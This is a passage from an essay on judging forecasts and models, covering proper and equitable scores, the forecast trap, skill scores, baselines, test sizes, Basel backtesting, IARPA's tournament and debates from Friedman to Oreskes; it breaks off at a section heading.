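The statistician knows more than the other two and wins on only one measure out of four. The trouble is that the other three measures are lowest, on average, for some number other than the mean. A score is *consistent* for a target, such as the mean, if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting that target. Squared error is consistent for the mean. Absolute error is consistent for the median, which in this simulation was less than half the mean, so the pessimist's tiny number came out slightly ahead. (This is also why absolute error pushes probabilities to 0 or 1, the only values a yes/no outcome can take.)

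The absolute percentage error is the size of the error divided by the outcome. In three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007, between 44 and 52 percent of respondents used it. In Gneiting's simulation, the best strategy on this measure is to forecast as close to zero as possible. On a day when the price is almost zero, a forecast that is too high produces a very large percentage error, while a forecast near zero can never be wrong by more than 100 percent.

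Someone who needs a single number should therefore name the target and use a score consistent with it, or else tell forecasters the score in advance. When the statistician knew the score and could adjust the forecast to suit it, the average absolute error fell from 0.97 to 0.86. The target should come from the decision. The AI testing laboratory described earlier wanted the date by which there was a 10 percent chance that a model would beat its hardest test. That date is a *quantile*, the point below which a stated share of the probability lies. A score consistent with the α-quantile, for a forecast *x* and an outcome *y*, is

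$$S(x,y) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(x-y) & \text{if } y \le x \\ \alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y > x \end{cases}$$

With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for each month the model arrives before the forecast date and 0.1 for each month it arrives after. This score therefore suits a laboratory for which a month without a test is nine times as bad as a month of having the test ready before it is needed.

Some targets have no such score. Banks often use conditional value-at-risk, roughly the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, and Gneiting shows that no score is strictly consistent for it. A bank that asks forecasters for this figure alone has no sound way to rank them by their average score.

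### What "equitable" scores encourage

When nobody states a target for a forecasting system, the choice of score determines it. Meteorologists have long used *equitable* scores, which give every constant forecast the same expected result in the local climate. These scores were designed to prevent a forecaster in a desert from doing well by predicting "dry" every day. One of them, SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space), is now commonly used to test rain forecasts from physics-based and machine-learning models.

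Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, worked out which forecasts do best on such scores. They imagined one weather system crossing nine places, from very dry to very wet, with the same outlook in each: a 65 percent chance of some rain, a 23 percent chance of more than 5 mm and a 2.5 percent chance of more than 10 mm. The mean of this outlook is 2.9 mm and the median is 2.5 mm. But to do best on one widely studied type of equitable score with a single forecast, a forecaster would have to predict 11.6 mm in the driest place, even though the chance of that much rain was about 1 percent, and 0 mm in the wettest, even though rain was more likely than not.

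Suppose an event happens on a share *q* of days in some place. The simplest equitable score gives a penalty of *q* for a false alarm and 1 − *q* for a miss, so always forecasting the event and never forecasting it have the same expected penalty, *q*(1 − *q*). In the cost-loss model, the penalties for a false alarm and a miss equal the regrets of a user whose cost-loss ratio is *q*. Using the score therefore amounts to assuming that everyone wants to act whenever the event is more likely than usual for that place.

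Some users' costs may depend on the local climate, as in a desert town with no drains, where even moderate rain does unusual damage. But a builder whose fresh concrete spoils in 5 mm of rain has the same costs in a dry climate as in a wet one. Taggart and Loveday recommend deciding which behaviour a score should encourage before adopting it. For rain forecasts with many kinds of user, they see advantages in forecasting the mean, partly because means add up correctly across hours and across a river's catchment.

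Jolliffe and Stephenson found that a score for probabilities cannot be both proper and equitable. This holds for smooth scores, but Taggart and Loveday found scores with sudden jumps that are both. The drawback is that the version for yes/no events depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the local frequency. If that frequency is 10 percent, a forecaster who moves from 11 to 99 percent gets the same score.

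### The forecast trap

The cost-loss model assumes that the user's action does not affect the event. But a fishery manager's quota changes how many fish there will be next year, and a model with a good forecasting score can then lead to bad decisions. Boettiger (2022) demonstrated this in *The Forecast Trap* by running the same simulated fishery under different models and comparing the results.

In the simpler example, a manager measures the stock of one species each year, sets a catch limit and wants the largest long-run harvest. The manager has two models of how fast the stock grows at each size, and uses each one to calculate the best policy. One model's growth curve is close to the true curve almost everywhere, while the other's is far from it. The accurate model scored clearly better on a proper scoring rule over 100 runs of 100 years, but managing by the inaccurate model left more fish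 in the water and earned substantially more money.

This happens because the best policy depends on one feature of the curve, the stock size at which growth peaks. To get the largest sustained harvest, the manager should keep the stock at roughly that size. The inaccurate model is wrong about how fast the fish multiply but right about where growth peaks. The accurate model puts the peak at too small a stock, so its policy leads to overfishing.

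Learning from experience made the results worse. Boettiger started a simulated manager with 99 percent confidence in the model that gave the good policy, and had the manager update that confidence as data came in. After one round, the manager was nearly certain of the other model. By Boettiger's measure, the value of this learning was −58 percent of what the good-policy model would have earned alone, and −32 percent when the manager could choose among 42 models. Nothing alerted the manager to the mistake, because the accurate model had predicted the small stock and poor catches.

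A more complicated example had the same result. The manager had to balance the harvest of herring and striped bass against the conservation of cormorants, without being able to count the herring. Using the model that accurately forecast bass and cormorants led to a steady decline in both and achieved 38 percent of the best attainable outcome. A model with much worse forecasts came close to 100 percent.

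The proper scores worked as they should, but the true model was not among the candidates. A true model would have had both the best expected score and the best policy, because every user prefers the ideal forecaster. That general result does not cover the choice between two wrong models. One can be closer to the truth on average but further from it on the one feature that matters for the decision. Scoring the models by the user's losses would catch the error in principle, but here the manager would have to fish for years under each model's policy to measure those losses.

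Boettiger suggests considering a wider range of models and choosing policies that work tolerably under most of them. The manager could also try an action that is not optimal under any of the models, such as cutting the quota for a few years, which would let the stock grow to sizes where the favoured model's errors are easier to see. Boettiger acknowledges that the simulations prove only that the trap is possible, not how common it is in real fisheries, though he expects it more often in complex systems that managers can only partly observe.

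### The forecaster's dilemma

Users with a lot to lose care most about disasters, but if they grade forecasters only on the cases in which a disaster happened, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. The public usually judges forecasters this way. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with a case from Italy, where a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public before a 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

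The Brier score is proper only when graders apply it to every forecast, or to a selection that does not depend on what happened. Suppose a river floods on 10 days out of 100 and nobody can tell which days are riskier. An honest forecaster says 10 percent every day, and an alarmist says 90 percent. If graders score only the ten flood days, the honest forecaster gets 0.81 and the alarmist gets 0.01, where lower is better. Over all 100 days, the honest forecaster gets 0.09 and the alarmist gets 0.73.

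The problem affects skilled forecasters too. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a perfect forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance about each outcome, and an "extremist" had the same knowledge but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, however, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12.

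*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) illustrates the reversal with an example from retail. A shop runs out of strawberries by midday, and the manager asks whether the forecast predicted this. On most such days, demand was higher than anyone could have expected, so even a calibrated forecast will look too low. The remedy is to group days by their forecast. For example, the manager can fairly take all the days with a high forecast and check how demand turned out, because calibrated forecasts will pass that test.

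A milder version of the problem affects the critical success index, a popular measure for rare events. It divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, so it leaves out days when a forecaster correctly predicted no event. Loveday and colleagues simulated an ideal forecaster and a rival who doubled every probability, up to a maximum of 100 percent. In all six versions of the experiment, the rival had a worse Brier score but a better average critical success index.

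*Weighted* scores let graders concentrate on disasters without this bias. They keep every case and put the emphasis on particular outcome levels, which the graders choose in advance. For a river, let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the water stays at or below level *z*, and let *y* be the level it reaches. The weighted version of the CRPS is

$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

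where the term in bold is 1 if the water stayed at or below *z* and 0 otherwise. Setting the weight *w*(*z*) to 1 everywhere gives the ordinary CRPS. A city that cares only about floods can set it to 1 above the top of the flood wall and 0 below. On a flood day, forecasters then lose points for having given high water too little probability. On a quiet day they lose points for having given it too much, and it is this second charge that makes alarmism expensive.

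Because the score gives no weight to anything below the top of the wall, two forecasters who agree about floods get the same score even if they disagree about everything else. That may be right for the city, but floods are rare, so it can take many years to find out which forecaster is better. Lerch and colleagues point to a classical theorem suggesting that tests based on the ordinary, unweighted logarithmic score are better at detecting a real difference between two forecasters. A city with a short record might therefore use the unweighted score to look for evidence of general skill, and the weighted one to estimate how much that skill helps in a flood.

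## Setting the pass mark

A score becomes a success criterion only when somebody decides how good it has to be, and that requires a comparison. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the pooled results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
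|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6 percent. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

This doesn't mean that Finley's forecasts were worthless. Percentage correct counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which suits only a user whose cost-loss ratio is one half. A user with ratio *a* who acted on Finley's warnings, instead of never protecting, would have gained 1 − *a* on each of the 28 occasions when the warning was right and lost *a* on each of the 72 false alarms. The warnings were therefore worth following for anyone with a ratio below 0.28. (Below about 0.01, it would have been cheaper still to protect on every occasion.)

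Gilbert and the philosopher C. S. Peirce each proposed a score that gives no credit for luck. Gilbert calculated that a random forecaster issuing 100 warnings would have caught about 1.8 tornadoes, and he subtracted these from Finley's total before working out the success rate. This gave 0.216, where 1 is perfect. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (55 percent) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm (2.6 percent), which gives 0.523. Both scores show that Finley had some skill, but with a pass mark of 0.5 he would have failed on Gilbert's score and passed on Peirce's.

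### Skill scores and baselines

A *skill score* builds the comparison into the number. If *S* is the system's score, $S_{base}$ is the baseline's score and $S_{perfect}$ is the best possible score, then

$$\text{skill} = \frac{S - S_{base}}{S_{perfect} - S_{base}}$$

For the Brier score, where a perfect record scores 0, this simplifies to $1 - S/S_{base}$. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the baseline, and a negative skill is worse than the baseline. The ten rain forecasts that Brier graded scored 0.095, against 0.21 for a constant forecast, so their skill was 0.55. Finley made 95 errors, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced 51, so his skill by percentage correct was 1 − 95/51, or −0.86.

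The most common baseline is the historical frequency. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses it for one of its headline measures, the number of days ahead that its temperature forecasts stay at least 25 percent better than a forecast of the usual climate for the season. Richardson reports in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* that this range was four to five days in the late 1990s and has since risen to nine or ten. The centre could measure that progress because it kept the pass mark and the baseline fixed for decades.

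A forecast of "no change" is usually harder to beat than the historical frequency for quantities that change slowly, such as tomorrow's temperature or next month's unemployment rate, but it is much too easy to beat for quantities that grow steadily. Suppose a company's computing capacity has doubled every year and now stands at 400 units. A forecasting system predicts 700 for next year, and the true figure is 760. The system misses by 60 and "no change" misses by 360, so the system's skill against "no change" is 0.83. Extending the trend would have given 800, which misses by only 40, so the system's skill against that baseline is −0.5. Forecasters of AI progress deal mostly with quantities that grow steadily, so they should normally have to beat a trend.

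A rival system is the strictest baseline, and sometimes the only informative one. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a score like "85 percent of questions right" depends entirely on how hard the questions are. When nobody has a good measure of difficulty, the practical solution is to give the same questions to several forecasters, including some whose ability is already known.

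The baseline should be whatever the user would rely on without the system. A ministry that already pays for a panel of experts learns little from hearing that a new program beats the historical frequency. The baseline also has to be available before the event. Brier's constant forecast of 30 percent was the frequency of rain on the same ten occasions, which nobody could have known beforehand. This made the baseline slightly too hard to beat. The forecasters won easily anyway, but in a close contest the same mistake could reverse the result.

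### How many questions a test needs

Even a fair comparison can give the wrong result by luck. Suppose a system gives each of many unrelated events a 5 percent chance, and a user wants to know whether the true frequency is 10 percent. That error would matter to anyone with a cost-loss ratio between 5 and 10 percent.

The user has to accept two risks. One is failing a sound system, which the user might limit to 5 percent. The other is passing a faulty one. If the user wants an 80 percent chance of catching the fault (statisticians call this chance the test's *power*), the second risk is 20 percent. Over *n* questions, a sound system should see about 0.05*n* events and a faulty one about 0.10*n*. The pass mark has to lie between them, 1.645 standard deviations above the sound system's expected count and 0.84 below the faulty system's. Both conditions hold when

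$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.84\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}}{0.10 - 0.05}\right)^2 \approx 150$$

With 150 questions, the user expects 7.5 events from a sound system and 15 from a faulty one, and the formula puts the boundary at about 12. The formula approximates the counts with a bell curve, which makes the test look slightly more reliable than it is. An exact calculation shows that failing systems at 12 or more events would reject a sound system 7.4 percent of the time and catch a faulty one 83 percent of the time. Raising the boundary to 13 lowers those rates to 3.9 and 75 percent.

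The number of questions needed rises steeply as the error to be detected gets smaller. Telling 5 percent from 6 percent takes about 3,100 questions. Telling 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 790, even though the true frequency is double the forecast, because the events are so rare. It therefore makes sense to start from the smallest error that would change the user's decision, then work out whether a test to detect it is feasible.

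These figures assume that the questions are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then *N* questions carry only as much information as

$$N_{eff} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 150 questions are worth about 18, and no number of extra questions can raise the total above 20. Twenty questions about how AI models will score on twenty tests, for instance, may all depend on whether one company releases its next model before the deadline. Spreading questions over unrelated subjects helps much more than adding to their number. If the 150 questions came from ten unrelated subjects, with the same correlation inside each subject and none between them, they would be worth about 88.

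### Presidential elections

American presidential elections combine small numbers with strong correlation. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) asked how long a skilled forecaster would need to build a better record than a pundit who guesses by coin toss. A forecaster who calls 75 percent of elections correctly, as the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight did over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead. A forecaster with 95 percent accuracy needs 24 years, and one with 55 percent accuracy needs 2,236 years.

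They also imagined a recurring contest in which one candidate always has a true 89 percent chance of winning. A forecaster who always said 89 percent would need 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of one who always said 85. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because by the formula for expected squared error, saying 85 instead of 89 percent adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score for each election, and it could mislead only someone who acts at a threshold between the two figures. The 96 years are more troubling, because everybody would care about the difference between a good forecaster and a coin flip.

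The fifty state results in each election add less evidence than fifty independent results would, because when polls miss in one state, they tend to miss in the same direction in others. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treated that model as the truth, and calculated how long it would take to distinguish its forecasts from those of its rivals. Distinguishing them from *The Economist*'s forecast took 21 elections, or 84 years, using the Brier score on individual states, and 1,208 years using the squared error in electoral votes, which decide the presidency. Both figures are probably too low, since the simulation assumed that elections would not change in the meantime.

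Grimmer and colleagues accept that people can rule out some forecasts by other means, such as checking whether the statistical method is sound, but they doubt that such arguments can decide between serious rivals. For a purpose like this one, a success criterion based only on the record of past winners would be impossible to apply within the system's lifetime.

### The Basel test of banks' loss forecasts

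Bank regulators can't be sure whether a bank's risk model is accurate, even with a new outcome to check every trading day. Under rules from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, a large bank that uses its own model of trading risk must state a loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in 100. Supervisors count the *exceptions*, the days on which the bank lost more. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorted banks into three zones by their exceptions over the latest 250 trading days: green for up to four, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more.

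An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. The Committee's current text, *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which has renamed the yellow zone "amber", supplies the probabilities from which this table follows:

| Share of days the model really covers | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
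| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single boundary works well. If regulators failed every bank with five or more exceptions, they would fail more than a tenth of the accurate models and still pass 44 percent of the models that cover only 98 percent of days. If they failed only banks with ten or more, they would hardly ever fail an accurate model, but they would pass 78 percent of the models that cover 97 percent of days. Passing those models matters because, if trading results follow a bell curve, the accurate loss figure is nearly 25 percent larger than the one from a model with 97 percent coverage.

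The Committee responded by making the penalty gradual. A bank's required capital depends on its own risk estimate times a multiplier. The multiplier is now 1.5 in the green zone, rises in steps through the middle zone from 1.7 at five exceptions to 1.92 at nine, and reaches 2 in the red zone. A bank in the middle zone can also present other evidence about its model before the supervisor acts. An unlucky bank therefore loses some money without having its model judged faulty, and every bank has a reason to improve.

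The error rates hold only if exceptions on different days are independent. Market losses tend to come in bursts, so the true rates are probably higher. The count also doesn't measure sharpness, so a bank could avoid every exception by predicting enormous losses, but it has little reason to, because a higher estimate raises the capital it must hold. The Basel Committee admitted that the test had limited power, but preferred an imperfect rule that everybody could see to a supervisor's unaided judgement. That preference seems right when the people under test have money at stake and would dispute any verdict based on judgement alone.

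### IARPA's yearly targets

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set a pass mark relative to a baseline. Its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), invited research teams to compete at combining many people's forecasts of world events. The baseline was the plain average of forecasts from a separate group that the government's evaluators would recruit. Each team's average squared error had to be lower than the baseline's by 20 percent in the first year, 35 in the second, 50 in the third and more than 50 in the fourth. (The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led one of the teams, later remembered the targets as 20, 30, 40 and 50.) IARPA would choose about 100 questions a year and decide whether to fund another year based partly on the results.

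Five teams took part from 2011. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015* that his team, the Good Judgment Project, passed the fourth-year target in the first year and in every later year, and that the other teams did not. IARPA continued working only with Good Judgment, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*.

The size of Good Judgment's win is less certain. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts Good Judgment 60 percent ahead of the control group and 40 percent ahead of the other teams. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government case study, reports an improvement of about 70 percent over the benchmark after two years, more than the other four teams' improvements combined. These results are hard to reconcile if both used the Brier score in the same way. A 40 percent lead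 over the other teams would imply that they had typically cut the control group's error by a third, and four such improvements would total more than 70 percent. The accounts may cover different periods or use different comparisons. *Forecasting Tournaments* also reports that Good Judgment's best method was on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts, but this figure, like Finley's 96.6 percent, means little without a baseline.

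Because IARPA picked the questions and ran the baseline, no team could meet its criterion by choosing easy questions or a weak baseline. But the criterion tested whole programmes, including how well each one recruited and managed its volunteers, and four of the five had trouble finding and keeping enough people. The results therefore couldn't show which methods worked. Good Judgment learned that from its own experiments, in which it randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions and found, for example, that a short training course improved accuracy by about 10 percent.

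IARPA also set targets for communication, because accuracy was only part of the purpose. Users had to score at least 85 percent in the second year, and 95 percent in the third, on a test of whether they understood the forecasts.

### How much improvement is possible

A skill target of 50 percent was too low for one team forecasting world politics, but in other fields even an ideal forecaster would miss it. Suppose the favourite in every match of a league has a true 65 percent chance of winning. A forecaster who knew this could expect a Brier score of 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23, while forecasting 50 percent for every match scores 0.25. The highest possible skill against that baseline is then 9 percent. If the true chance were 95 percent, it would be 81 percent. Nobody can observe true probabilities, so people can't calculate this maximum for a real set of questions and have to guess it from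 how soon better methods stop improving the scores.

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on thousands of American football and baseball games and about 100 films, and found the markets only slightly more accurate. The football model used only the home team's usual advantage and each side's record over its last 16 games. Its root mean squared error in forecasting the final points difference was about 13.7 points, against 13.3 for the betting market, a gap of 3 percent. For films' opening takings, the market's advantage was about 6 percent. Goel and colleagues suggested that there may be severe limits to prediction, and that buyers should weigh the cost of a market against a possibly modest benefit.

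Daniel Reeves, who worked on that study, returned to it in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). AI forecasters were by then close to the best humans, and the dispute was about whether they would soon level off. Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that the same gap can look large. A baseline that used only home advantage missed by 14.5 points. Adding the quality of the two teams improved the forecast by 0.8 points, and the market improved it by another 0.4, half as much again. Sports leagues also try to keep their games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. The film model already used the number of screens that would show each film and the number of people who had searched for it online.

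Both readings are arithmetically correct but use different baselines. The size of the market's lead also depends on the score, since a 3 percent lead in root mean squared error is a lead of about 6 percent in mean squared error. The small figure is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to pay for a market when a spreadsheet is free. Neither figure is much help in judging whether forecasting has reached its limit, because a small last improvement may mean either that little remains to be learned or that nobody has yet found the next useful piece of information.

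Alexander also argued that world politics leaves more room for skill than football does. On the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters beat a constant 50 percent by 0.13 Brier points, while the football markets beat it by 0.04. That comparison probably overstates the difference in skill. If only 20 percent of a site's questions resolve "yes", someone who knows nothing about politics can answer "20 percent" to all of them, score 0.16, and beat the constant 50 percent by 0.09. Alexander thought there was about a 70 percent chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best human forecasters. The evidence does not rule that out, but it gives no firm figure for a pass mark. A sponsor could therefore set the mark at what the user's decision needs, check that some existing system comes close to it on similar questions, and raise it in the next round if everyone passes.

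### What to fix before the outcomes are known

A pass mark protects the user only if nobody can adjust the test afterwards. Suppose a system with no skill has a 5 percent chance of passing any single test by luck. If its builders can try ten independent tests and publish the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 40 percent. Variations on one test are not fully independent, so the chance would be lower in practice, but still above 5 percent.

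The rule for choosing questions should be written down before the test starts, along with the test's end date. IARPA let the teams nominate questions, but its programme manager decided which ones everybody had to answer. The rule also has to cover skipped questions, since a system that answers only the obvious questions will have an excellent average score. One solution is to score each skipped question using the baseline's forecast, so that skipping it gives the system no advantage over the baseline.

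The *score* and the *baseline* need enough detail for a stranger to compute them. For example, "better than the historical frequency" is incomplete without the years to include, and "better than the trend" is incomplete without the starting point of the trend line.

*Aggregation* covers both how to combine several people's forecasts into one and how to average the scores. If one question stays open for 300 days and another for 30, averaging all the daily scores gives the long question ten times the weight of the short one. IARPA avoided this by averaging within each question first. If a system updates its forecasts, the baseline has to update on the same days, because almost anyone can forecast an election better on the eve of the vote than a year earlier.

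Ambiguous cases cause the most arguments, and forecasters can prevent many of them by careful wording. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 percent, and that forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed often say the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. A numerical probability and a deadline remove those excuses, but the description of the event can still be vague. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

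Precise wording can also lose what the user cared about. Popular Science gives the example of an American intelligence assessment that "friction" over Taiwan would grow. Policymakers find that statement meaningful, but nobody can grade it. With its clients, Good Judgment writes a cluster of narrower questions that together come close to the original one. The success criterion then has to specify how to combine the answers, or each side can point to the question that suits it.

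Some doubtful cases will remain, and the rules should specify who decides them, from what evidence, and when to cancel a question. The Basel rules settle one such dispute about outcomes in advance. A bank's result for the day can include fees and trades made after the model ran, so its supervisor counts exceptions once with the actual results and once as if the bank had left its positions unchanged, and uses the higher count. Finley counted a tornado warning as correct only if the path of a funnel-shaped cloud lay clearly within the district during the forecast period. But his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

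## Whether a model answers only for the questions it was built for

Rules written before a test protect the result only for the questions in that test, and most models produce answers to other questions too. The fruit grower's frost model may also produce rainfall figures, possibly terrible ones. Its builders can reply that nobody hired them to forecast rain. This reply assumes that a model should be judged only on the questions its builders meant it to answer. Builders can fairly use that principle to dismiss irrelevant complaints about a good model, but they can also misuse it to avoid relevant complaints about a bad one.

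### Friedman's case for narrow tests

The economist Milton Friedman gave the thesis its best-known defence in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Critics had complained that economic theory treats firms as if they calculated how to earn the most profit, when many managers say they price at average cost. Friedman replied that every useful theory leaves out most of the world, so unrealistic assumptions alone do not discredit a theory. He argued that the only relevant test is whether the theory predicts well for the class of phenomena it is meant to explain. The essay remains the most cited work on method in twentieth-century economics, according to a Cambridge volume about it.

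Friedman's first example was the formula for the distance a body falls in *t* seconds, ½*gt*² feet, where *g* is about 32. It holds exactly only in a vacuum, but it works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, where the air pressure is 15 pounds per square inch. At the same pressure it fails badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, where the air is much thinner. By the formula, that ball would be travelling at 800 feet per second after falling 10,000 feet, but a real ball stops speeding up long before it lands. People had to drop things to find out where the formula is reliable, because they couldn't have worked it out from how close the air pressure is to zero. Friedman considered the resulting list of circumstances part of the theory.

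Friedman's second example was cigarette companies. He expected economists to predict the effect of a permanent tax rise on cigarette prices fairly well by treating the companies as perfect competitors, firms too small to influence the price. The same assumption gave the wrong answer about price controls in the Second World War. Perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes at the legal price as costs rose, but production increased substantially, presumably because each company wanted to protect its brand and market share. Friedman saw no contradiction in using the assumption for the tax but not for the price controls.

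The argument works well against people who reject a theory just because it simplifies. But Friedman also conceded that a theory's success for one purpose gives us more confidence in it for another, by an amount that depends on how closely the purposes are related. If that is right, failure on a closely related question should reduce our confidence, and the simple form of the thesis does not account for this.

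### Hausman's used car

In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1992) granted for the sake of argument that economists want nothing from a theory except good predictions of the intended kind, but showed that Friedman's conclusion still doesn't follow. Friedman's reasoning seems to be that a good theory predicts well in its intended class, so the only test of a theory is whether it does that, and everything else about it is irrelevant. Hausman applied the same reasoning to a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test would be to drive it, and whatever a mechanic finds under the hood would be irrelevant.

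Hardly anyone buys a car on a road test alone, because the test covers only a small sample of the driving the car will do. Buyers also look under the hood because they care about the journeys the test leaves out. If they could easily check every future journey, they would have no reason to look. People have the same reason to examine how a theory works, because they need it most where they don't yet know whether its predictions are correct.

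Some faults don't matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska, and a good mechanic can tell a worn part from a dangerous one. Inspection is also less important when a car has a long record of running well, so Hausman would worry less about a friend's old Mustang that had run for seven years without trouble. Inspection helps most after a breakdown or when the owner plans to drive somewhere new.

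The economist Herbert Simon pointed out, in a comment on Friedman's essay, that sometimes nobody has checked a model's predictions. Friedman's defenders said it didn't matter how managers think as long as prices and quantities came out as if firms had maximized their profits. But nobody had observed that they did, and Simon couldn't imagine how anyone could, since an outside tester is no better than the firm at finding the most profitable choice. In such a case, evidence about how managers make decisions is some of the best available.

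### Parker's adequacy for purpose

Hausman's mechanic has to know where the car is going, and the philosopher of science Wendy Parker built a theory of testing around that requirement in *Model Evaluation* (2020). On her *adequacy-for-purpose* view, people should judge a model by whether it serves a stated use, not by how closely it resembles the world overall. Most scientific models contain assumptions that their builders know are false, so it makes little sense to test whether the model as a whole is true. A test can instead support the claim that the model will do a particular job.

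For Parker, a model's job includes the user, the method of use, the circumstances and the goal, as well as the thing the model represents. A very accurate set of equations can fail to explain anything to a user who can't follow them. A weather model can work well with one method of estimating today's conditions and badly with another, because one of the model's simplifications magnifies the second method's errors. Parker's main real-world example is a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. It had to run fast enough to test many policies within a five-year programme, so a more realistic but slower model could have been worse for this purpose.

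A flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota, shows how much the consequences of a forecast can depend on its user. *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, describes two "outlooks" that the National Weather Service issued in 1997, some weeks before the Red River peaked. They projected that the river would reach 47.5 feet with no more rain or snow and 49 feet with some, but local officials read these projections as facts about how high the water would get. The town prepared for 51 feet, the river rose to just over 54, and the damage came to between $1 billion and $2 billion. The failure was due partly to the low figures and partly to how officials read them, and a score computed from the river levels alone would not detect the misreading.

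Parker also distinguishes adequacy in one instance from adequacy across a type of use. A model is adequate in one instance if using it that time achieves the goal, even by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if it would very probably achieve the goal whenever a certain kind of user applied it in a certain way under certain conditions. Parker imagines hurricane forecasters who want to know whether the sea will rise above dangerous levels at certain places in the next 48 hours. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate tonight cares about tonight's forecast, but before the storm arrives, the mayor can only have evidence about how well forecasts of that type perform.

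Evidence about whether a model suits a particular purpose comes from several sources. The design alone can rule a model out. A climate model whose ocean has no currents, for example, can't show how currents will change. Engineers sometimes test components separately against limits they set in advance. The most direct evidence is a sample of real uses of the intended type, but that is not always available. A model that predicts how radioactive material would spread after a nuclear accident, for example, needs to be tested before one happens. The modellers can test it on other materials at other sites, but if those sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result is only weak support.

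Component tests can also mislead, because a large error in one part does not count against the model if another part reliably cancels it. This makes the mechanic's work harder than Hausman's comparison suggests. The errors may stop cancelling, however, if conditions change.

### Oreskes on accurate models that are wrong

Oreskes doubts that a good record of predictions tells us much about a model. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's system did, until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits many decades later. Ptolemaic astronomers had kept adding small circles to the planets' paths until the results fitted the observations. Modellers now call such adjustment *calibration*, and Oreskes warns that unlimited calibration makes a model impossible to refute, because modellers can hide any flaw with further adjustments. Ptolemy's system was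 adequate for someone who only wanted to know where Mars would appear next month, but it was a very bad guide to how the planets are arranged.

On this account, accurate predictions are rare except for systems that repeat themselves or have only a few measurable variables. Weather forecasters do well partly because they get so much practice. The US National Weather Service makes about 10 million forecasts a year, and forecasters have corrected their models after many failures. People who predict how forests or groundwater will change over decades don't get that practice. Follow-up studies found that groundwater models typically failed because outside influences changed unexpectedly, often through human activities such as pumping, irrigation and the growth of cities. Adding more detail may not help, because each new process makes a model more realistic but also adds quantities to measure and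 makes it harder to tell what a successful test has shown.

Some long-range forecasts are now old enough to check, and the groundwater studies suggest that a fair check separates a model's mistakes from its users' mistaken guesses about the outside world. Oreskes therefore seems to go too far in concluding that scientists should avoid definite long-range predictions and offer "what if" scenarios instead. Her reason is that nobody can check a long-range forecast in time to learn from it.

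### Three questions that the thesis runs together

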